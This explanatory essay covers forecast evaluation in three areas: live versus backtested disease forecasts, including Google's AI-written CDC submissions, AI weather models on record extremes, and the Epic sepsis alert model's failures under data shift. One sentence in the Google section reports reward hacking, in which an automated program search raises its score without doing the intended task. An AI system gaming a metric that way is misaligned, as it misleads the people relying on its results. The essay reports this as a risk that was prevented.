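A New Zealand project shows how data revisions affect comparisons between a model's live estimates and its later ones. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* describes how Plank and colleagues sent health officials 15 weekly reports between June and October 2025. After the season, they compared the estimates in those reports with new ones based on the complete data. For COVID-19 cases, they also reran the trend model using the final figures only up to each original date, which isolates the effect of revisions.

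Late reports made COVID-19 case counts look too low, and in late July the live estimates showed cases falling faster than they really were. Live estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions were too high in most weeks. Officials added some patients late and later reclassified others as not having been admitted for COVID-19. Hospitals revised their influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) figures much less, and the live estimates for these were closer to the final ones.

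A forecaster therefore can't correct every series by assuming that the first report is 80% of the final figure. The correction for each series has to come from its old snapshots, which show how its figures changed. Plank and colleagues had only one finished dataset for earlier seasons, so they could not estimate a correction in advance. They now have 15 weekly snapshots, from which they could estimate, for example, how likely a count of 80 is to become 100 by the time it is a week old.

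The project's forecasts had high coverage in a test that was only partly live. The evaluation includes forecasts dated from 4 May onward, but the team was still developing the forecasts when it sent its early reports, and its reports had not included any by late July.

### The 2025–26 live test

Google began submitting AI-written forecasts to the CDC's influenza challenge when it opened in November 2025, and soon afterwards to the COVID-19 and RSV hubs. The forecasts were due weekly and covered hospital admissions in each state up to four weeks ahead. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributing teams' models, so its participation was public during the season.

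Since the backtest, Google had changed the system to combine many AI-written models instead of choosing one. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases, even RSV, which had little past data to learn from. In April, Google Research (2026) had described its forecasts as at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google relied on its own analysis. In August, Bracher and Funk accepted that the system came top for all three diseases.

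The leaderboards scored forecasts on the logarithm of admissions, whereas the backtest used the ordinary scale, on which large states dominate the average. On the log scale, forecasting 80 when the outcome is 100 counts about the same as forecasting 800 when it is 1,000. The live ranking therefore can't be compared directly with the 11% improvement in the backtest. Martinson and colleagues found, in tests on past data, that using a log scale to choose programs prevented reward hacking, in which a search finds programs that raise the score without doing the job the score was meant to measure.

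Because the forecasts were live, they could not benefit from later revisions, and the outcomes could not have been in the language model's training data. They are therefore much better evidence than the backtest was that AI-written software can compete with the best human forecasts. One of the researchers, Nicholas Reich, also runs the leaderboards and advised Google on the project, so others have reason to check the scores, which they can do using the Hub's public archives.

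The live result does not confirm the 11% figure, because both the system and the season were different. It is also weak evidence of how often the system would win in future. If Google's system and the CDC's ensembles were equally good, and Google had an even, independent chance of winning on each disease, it would beat all three ensembles in one season out of eight. Topping a whole leaderboard is harder than beating one ensemble, but forecasts for states that share one winter wave are not independent tests.

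Past rankings have also changed from year to year. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), the CDC's influenza ensemble ranked second for accuracy in one season and fifth in the next. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review of the CDC's influenza challenge, found that no single type of model did consistently better than the others, though ensembles did better overall. That is encouraging for Google's switch to an ensemble, but results from a second and third season would be stronger evidence.

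The 2025–26 season was unusual. A new influenza variant, subclade K, brought flu to the northern hemisphere much earlier than normal. The CDC found that the combined peak of the three diseases was within its expected range, but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had predicted. The low COVID-19 peak that winter made the COVID-19 forecasts easier, and they have not yet been tested on anything like Omicron.

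The subclade K variant probably reached New Zealand from Australia in August 2025 and kept influenza unusually high into November and December. The country's forecasting team sent its last regular report on 3 October, so its high coverage for influenza comes almost entirely from the weeks before the unusual part of the season.

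## Weather models, from hindcasts to AI

A new variant or a change to a search engine can make a disease model's record out of date within weeks. Weather forecasting is more stable because air obeys the same physical laws as it did fifty years ago and doesn't respond to forecasts. Forecasters can also check a three-day forecast three days later, every day and at thousands of places. The world was about 1.4°C warmer in 2023 than in 1955, but that change was slow compared with the one in financial markets in March 2020.

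Forecasters also have an excellent archive. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) maintains ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines old observations with a modern physics-based model. Backtests should therefore work better for weather than for almost anything else, but they are much less reliable for forecasts of whole seasons and for weather more extreme than anything in the archive.

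### The checks at a forecasting centre

A forecasting centre usually starts by running a new model on past dates. APDRC's *Hindcast Skills* describes hindcasts from a US seasonal model for every calendar month from 1981 to 2005. Each hindcast was an ensemble, a set of 15 nine-month runs with slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the runs shows how uncertain the forecast is.

Forecasting centres also use hindcasts to measure a model's bias, such as a tendency to make the ocean too warm, so that they can subtract it from later forecasts. ECMWF began issuing seasonal forecasts in 1997 and calibrated them with hindcasts going back to 1987, according to van Oldenborgh, Balmaseda and colleagues (2005).

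The centre then compares the model with a forecaster who always predicts the average for the time of year:

**skill score = 1 − (mean squared error of the model ÷ mean squared error of predicting the average)**

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always forecasting the average scores 0. Suppose a model's forecasts of sea temperature in the central Pacific typically miss by 0.6°C. In winter, when the temperature is typically 1.2°C away from its average, the score is 1 − 0.36/1.44 = 0.75. In late spring, when it is typically only 0.6°C away, the same error gives a score of 0. *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble* (Barnston, Tippett and colleagues, 2017) tested eight seasonal models and found that most scored below zero on some forecasts made before spring for the months after it.

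If the hindcasts look good, the centre shadow-runs the new model alongside the old one. The new model has to work with live observations, including late and faulty ones. The centre keeps scoring the new model after it takes over. The group that runs the eight seasonal models has issued live forecasts every month since 2011, and it follows the hindcast method as closely as it can so that the two records are comparable.

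### El Niño hindcasts and live forecasts

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and affects weather around the world. Its cold counterpart is La Niña. Only a few major events of each type have occurred since forecasters began predicting them in the 1980s, so seasonal models get far fewer tests than daily weather models.

Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012), in *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, scored the live forecasts of 20 models, 12 of them physics-based. Their 2017 paper gives the average correlation between predicted and actual Pacific temperatures for those 12 models. It also gives hindcast results for seven models from the same forecasting project and for the eight newer models:

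| Months ahead | Hindcasts, 7 models, 1981–2010 | Live forecasts, 12 models, 2002–11 | Hindcasts, 8 newer models, 2002–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 6.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Up to about four months ahead, the live forecasts did almost as well as the hindcasts from the same project. At six and a half months, the correlation was 0.71 for the hindcasts and 0.54 for the live forecasts. Squaring these figures shows that the hindcasts explained about half of the variation in temperature, and the live forecasts less than a third.

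Hindsight is only one possible reason for the drop. The 2012 study attributes it to Pacific temperatures, which varied little between 2002 and 2011 and so gave forecasters less of a signal to predict. After adjusting for this, the study found the live forecasts slightly better than those of earlier decades. Ten years is also a short test. The study's slides, *Skill of Real-time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions during 2002-2011*, show that if the true correlation is 0.6, nine yearly forecasts can easily give a measured correlation anywhere from −0.11 to 0.90. With thirty years, the range is 0.31 to 0.79.

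But the decade was not hard for the newer models to predict. Their hindcasts scored 0.78 at six and a half months for 2002–11, compared with 0.75 for 1982–2010. The newer models may be better, and Barnston and colleagues thought that hindsight gave them only a slight advantage. The gap also shrinks when each group's forecasts are averaged before scoring. The newer models' hindcasts then score 0.80 and the live forecasts 0.75. These comparisons can't show how much of the original gap was due to hindsight, because the models and the years differ too.

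The El Niño of 1997–98 raises the same difficulty. Landsea and Knaff (2000) examined 12 models that had forecast it in real time and found that none predicted even half of its peak strength six to eleven months ahead. Hindcasts from the eight newer models reproduced the event well, although they underestimated its strength at longer lead times. Models had improved by then, but their developers also knew what had happened.

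Live forecasts are also slow to reflect a change. IRI's *How Good Have ENSO Forecasts Been Lately?* reports that physics-based forecasts from 2012 to 2014 often lagged several months behind the observations, and that the lag grew with the lead time. COVID-19 forecasts had similar trouble at turning points.

### How later knowledge enters a hindcast

A cleaner way to measure the effect of hindsight is to change only what the forecaster knows, keeping the model and the years the same. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) did this for bias correction in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*. They split the hindcasts of nine El Niño models into an early period (1982–98) and a later one, which they used for testing. Their "fair" correction used each model's average forecast from the early period, while the "unfair" one used its average from the test period, which a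 live forecaster could not have known.

Suppose a model runs 0.5°C too warm in the early period and 1.5°C too warm in the later one. The fair correction subtracts 0.5°C from the later forecasts, leaving them 1°C too warm, while the unfair correction subtracts 1.5°C. Because 0.5°C above normal is enough to count as El Niño, the fairly corrected forecasts would show one in an ordinary month. Risbey and colleagues found an error of about this size in one real model's forecasts six months ahead.

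At that lead, the unfair correction gave better forecasts for almost every model. For the worst-affected group, it came closer to the truth than the fair correction in about 80% of comparisons. It also changed the rankings, and two models near the top with the unfair correction were near the bottom with the fair one. Several models were somewhat worse than a simple regression on past data, and the unfair correction hid this.

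Researchers often try to solve the problem with cross-validation, leaving out the years around each forecast when they calculate the average. Risbey and colleagues left out up to seven years, and it made almost no difference. The remaining years still came from the test period, so they contained information about how the model's bias had changed.

Later knowledge can also enter a hindcast through its starting data, which may include more complete observations than forecasters had at the time, or through tuning, if developers adjust a model on the events it will later be tested on. It can also enter through corrections to the forecasts. In the 2017 comparison, one US model's short-range forecasts were too cold before 1999 and too warm afterwards, because of a change in how its starting data were prepared. Barnston and colleagues corrected the two periods separately for this model and for a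 second one that used the same starting data. This made sense for comparing models, but a forecaster in 1999 would not have known that the correction needed to change.

Even the fair method's results depend on which years are tested. When the correction came from the early years, the physics-based models beat the regression at predicting the start of El Niño in the later years. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, the models only matched the regression. In the original test, the models tended to drift warmer as they ran, which happened to help them predict warm events. The later period contained only about half a dozen such events, so this bias could easily be mistaken for skill.

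### AI models and the held-out year

Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models instead learn from ERA5 how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, for example, trained mainly on the weather from 1979 to 2017. An AI model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. It can produce a global forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a traditional model needs a supercomputer.

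*WeatherBench 2* (2023) is a public benchmark for comparing AI and physics-based weather models. It supplies training data, reference data and scoring methods based on those that forecasting centres use. Researchers run an out-of-time test by training a model on earlier years and scoring it on a held-out later year, such as 2020. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) shows that physics-based models were clearly better on the first WeatherBench, from 2020. By 2023, several AI models could beat ECMWF's best single forecast on most of the usual measures.

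A held-out year contains mostly ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 cases in 2020 in which the temperature at a point on their land grid broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. They checked about 245,000 points twice a day, so records made up about 0.09% of all cases. If a model's squared error were ten times as large in those cases as in the rest, its overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

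A held-out year therefore tests whether a model can forecast new examples of familiar weather. Google Flu Trends passed a similar test on an ordinary winter before it failed in the 2009 pandemic. Checking whether a model can forecast unprecedented weather requires a different test.

### Training without the strongest storms

One option is to remove a type of event from the training data and see whether the model can still predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained it on five versions of the 1979–2015 data:

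| Version | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every global snapshot with a tropical storm of about Category 3 or above |
| Random | The same number of snapshots, but none with those storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Snapshots with such storms in the western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Snapshots with such storms in the North Atlantic |

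Removing the strong storms meant losing a quarter of the data, so the random version served as a control for that loss. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on all 20 storms that reached about Category 5 between 2018 and 2023. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different sets of conditions.

The model trained without strong tropical storms was as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms, but it badly underestimated how intense those storms were. A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and in these storms it fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The strongest tropical storms left in the training data had reached about 988 hPa, and the model's forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than this, the model predicted that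 the storm would weaken.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the full and random versions reached Category 5 strength. Every forecast from the version without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none reached Category 5. An emergency manager relying on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 hurricane, with no sign in the forecast that it was unreliable. A test of average global accuracy would not have distinguished this version from the others.

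The model did better if its training data included strong storms from another ocean. When trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, it still predicted that the storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the full version. Intense storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures but did not help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. So the training data need to include events that work in the same way, though these can come from other places.

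Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other AI models, but they tested only one, and newer models differ from it. Their test was also severe, since developers normally keep all the strong storms in the training data. The next record-breaking storm would therefore usually exceed the storms in that data by less than in the test. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be accurate on average and still fail to extrapolate, but it doesn't show how often current models fail this way.

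### Colder and warmer climates

In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) varied the climate instead of the training data. They used three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS, to make a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The simulated world was about 2.9°C warmer than before industrialisation.

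All three models remained skilful. Their temperature errors were about as large in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat larger in 1955. This suggests that weather over a few days works much the same in a warmer world.

But the models' forecasts tended to drift back towards the climate they were trained on. In 2049, AIFS's forecasts cooled by 0.04°C per day and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07°C per day, or 0.7°C over ten days. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had also cooled by 0.03°C per day in 2023, so the extra drift in the warmer climate was about the same in both models. In 1955, AIFS's and GraphCast's forecasts warmed by 0.3°C over ten days. GraphCast's global average stayed almost steady in 2049 because its forecasts became too cold over land and too warm over the tropical oceans, and these errors offset each other. Averaging the banks' exception rates similarly obscured years of excess caution followed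 by a crisis.

No weather observations exist for 2049, so Rackow and colleagues scored the models against a physics-based simulation. ECMWF's physics-based model was part of that simulation, and AIFS and GraphCast had both trained partly on ECMWF data, which may have made the simulation easier for them to match. The test also measured average errors, so it provides little evidence of how well the models predict extremes.

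Researchers can also invent individual storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Storms like this could supply test cases missing from the archive. But their outcomes come from a model, so a test on them would measure agreement between models rather than accuracy.

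### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues looked for real events outside the training range. For each point on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the 1979–2017 data. They tested the models only on cases that broke those records. There were 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, in addition to the heat records.

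Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast beat GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The same happened in 2018. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. They also predicted too few records.

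Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based forecast is a single simulation of what might happen.

Suppose a simulation shows 40°C on ten different days. The temperature reaches 37°C on eight of those days and 43°C on the other two. An AI model that has learned this pattern will predict the average, 38.2°C:

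| Forecast | Typical error, all ten days | Error on the two hottest days |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 40°C | 3.0°C | 3.0°C |
| Average: 38.2°C | 2.4°C | 4.8°C |

The average is the better forecast overall, but it looks worse to anyone who checks only the hottest days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and it also affects tests that score COVID-19 forecasts only during surges.

Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other checks. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts and compared its false alarms with its missed records at each level. This should largely compensate for forecasts that are too moderate, and the physics-based model still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached the opposite result by converting each single forecast into a set of probabilities before scoring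 it. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most useful information about extremes in most settings, and the ranking was much the same even at record levels. According to Wessel and colleagues, such studies fit the conversion to the test data, so they show what the forecasts could offer with ideal processing rather than what a forecaster would have had. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also examines how the choice of method affects such rankings.

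### Ensembles on record heat

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing ensembles, as forecasting centres do. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to struggle with record-breaking weather too, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested this on record heat over land in 2022, comparing ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN. They also included ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since many weather services correct forecasts before issuing them.

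| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Improvement in Brier score for records | Actual records for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | 39–45% | | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column covers forecasts up to five days ahead, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, but ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble missed far more than the AI ensembles did. The statistical correction fixed most of the misses, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

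On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London broke the 1979–2017 record. Every run of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

The result depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the weather analysis that ECMWF prepares to start its forecasts, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage and did worse on some scores. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the original result, with Brier scores for records that were 10% to 19% better for FGN than for the physics-based ensemble, and 7% to 16% better for GenCast. All the ensembles missed more records at individual stations, where about half the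 records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles and 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics-based one.

This is strong evidence that AI ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble ECMWF was running in 2022. But the evidence covers only one year and one kind of extreme, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. The records were defined relative to 1979–2017, and both AI models had additional training on ECMWF's newer analyses, so their training data may have included some comparable heat. AI ensembles still need the same test on cold and wind records, where Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models performed worse.

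### AI models in operation

ECMWF made AIFS an operational model in February 2025, added an ensemble version that July, and runs both alongside its physics-based forecasts. Wessel and colleagues also tested the operational versions of GenCast and FGN. On ordinary temperatures three days ahead, GenCast's error score was 17% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and FGN's was 25% better. The statistical correction alone improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, so part of the AI models' lead comes from fixing errors that weather services already know how to fix.

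Tropical storms are a harder test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) used archived forecasts to compare the same three ensembles on the 2025 season. FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. These figures leave out 12 storms that too few runs had picked up. Across all 53, an average of 79% of FGN's runs contained the storm, compared with 66% of ECMWF's, but the study did not count false alarms.

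Both AI models still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, whereas the physics-based ensemble's average error was under 10%. This fits the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which the model predicted the paths but not the strength of storms unlike any in its training data. A forecaster in 2025 would have had good reason to use FGN to decide which stretch of coast to evacuate, but not to rely on it alone for wind strength.

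Good average results for storm paths can hide failures too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of storms from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Pangu-Weather is older than FGN and produces a single forecast, so newer ensembles may do better.

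Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel until further testing and development make the AI models reliable enough to use alone for purposes such as early warnings. They found that the AI models tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because they learned from the same data, so adding a second AI model protects a forecasting centre less than keeping a physics-based one. Most AI models also still need a physics-based system to turn the latest observations into a starting point for the forecast.

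## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and the CDC has estimated that one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops, so many hospitals use software that checks patients' electronic records for signs of it.

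Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 after fitting it to past records from three health care organisations. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model did much worse in a test at the University of Michigan than in Epic's own tests. Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020.

### From score to alert

The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital alerts staff when the score reaches 6, and Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8. The alert prompts a nurse or doctor to assess the patient and decide whether to order tests, antibiotics or fluids.

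Researchers usually judge a sepsis model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so it can't show the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert) or its alert burden (the number of alerts that staff have to deal with, most of which may be false).

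Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured all three at Michigan. They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their figures imply this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
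| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had often started treatment anyway, and only 183 of the patients with correct alerts, or about one for every 38 alerts, had not received antibiotics promptly.

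The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. A model with a better AUC could still produce too many false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, 31% of its alerts are correct, but this falls to 11% if only 2% of patients develop it.

### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

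University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. Michigan's test took place in ordinary years, so a sudden change in conditions doesn't explain the gap.

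Timing can also inflate a backtest score. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it raises the patient's risk score at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The backtest counts this as a correct warning 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the model's score rose. This differs from ordinary look-ahead leakage because the order was already in the record at 10:15.

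Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. They scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
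| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model did no better than guessing in the period when a warning would have been most useful. Part of the drop in performance may be because records contain little information early in a stay, but a doctor waiting for a warning would face the same limitation.

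Predicting when a patient will meet the formal definition of sepsis may also be the wrong goal. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use. An alert two hours before the patient met Sepsis-3 could therefore still come five hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

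### The break in spring 2020

COVID-19 changed who was in hospital within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
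|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. Their absence can raise the share of patients with alerts but not the total number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would have produced only 953 a day. The additional 410 reflect sicker patients, many of them presumably with COVID-19.

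Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision because of spurious alerts. On their account, the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because COVID-19 was now often the cause of a fever.

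However, nobody has shown that the extra alerts were less accurate. The study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy, and it notes that more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Many alerts may have correctly identified patients who were getting worse. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, and staff also had little time to spare.

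The hospital noticed quickly because nurses handled the alerts themselves. They could see there were too many without waiting for outcome data, and they could report the problem to a committee with the power to switch the model off. If Michigan followed the pattern across the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts had been above normal for no more than two weeks. By contrast, Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for two years, although the correct figures arrived every week.

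Too few alerts would have been much harder to notice, because a missed case doesn't interrupt anyone. Researchers had to study more than ten months of records to establish that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals monitor accuracy as well as collect complaints. They also list less obvious changes that can affect a model, such as a software update that alters the meaning of a field in the record or a change in payment rules that leads doctors to record sepsis more often.

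Slow changes can reduce a model's accuracy less. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took an intensive care model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more sepsis case than before and gave seven more false alarms. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models trained on records from 2016 to early 2020 that reached an AUC above 0.92 in 2021 and 2022. This is a good result for an out-of-time test across the pandemic, but the test left out most of 2020, when conditions changed fastest.

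### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Suppose a model produces 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. Another 20 patients develop sepsis without an alert. If staff ignore the alerts, 40% of them turn out to be correct. If staff act on them and prevent some of the cases, a later backtest counts each prevented case as a false alarm:

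| | Staff ignore alerts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Alerts counted as false | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Share of alerts counted as correct | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Measured sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The model is the same in all three columns, but it scores worse as the hospital saves more patients. A hospital that relied on this backtest might switch off a model that was preventing 30 cases. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* by simulating extra treatment in real patient records. The model's measured AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective.

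They also propose a correction. For the share of correct alerts, it amounts to adding the prevented cases back:

**corrected share = measured share + cases prevented ÷ alerts**

In the second column, that gives 20% + 20/100 = 40%. It is hard to know that treatment prevented 20 cases, because this requires an estimate of how well the treatment works, which will be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it can't yet be applied to a score that updates every 15 minutes.

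Retraining on such records can make things worse. A model that learns from the second column will estimate those patients' risk at half of what it would be without treatment. It may then stop producing alerts for them, and the prevented cases will return. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends models that predict what will happen to a patient under a stated treatment. Such models avoid this problem if researchers can estimate the treatment's effect.

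Measured accuracy can also stay high while a model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. These tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients now die sooner, and the model's predictions look even more accurate. Accuracy after deployment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how doctors used the predictions.

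A hospital could get a clean measurement by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients and scoring the model on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult because, once staff rely on the alerts, hiding them could put those patients at risk.

### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a decision rule would have performed, using records of decisions that people made in another way. One common method keeps only the cases in which the doctors did what the rule would have done, and gives each of them a weight:

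**weight = 1 ÷ probability that doctors took that action for such a patient**

Suppose a hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave antibiotics at once to every patient with an alert. Its past records cover 200 such patients, and doctors treated half of them at once:

| Blood pressure | Patients | Treated at once | Deaths among those treated | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
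| Low | 100 | 80 | 16 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Normal | 100 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 100 patients whom doctors treated at once, 17 died. This 17% overestimates the death rate under the new rule, because doctors had mostly chosen the sicker patients. Reweighting to correct for this gives 25 deaths among 200 patients, or 12.5%.

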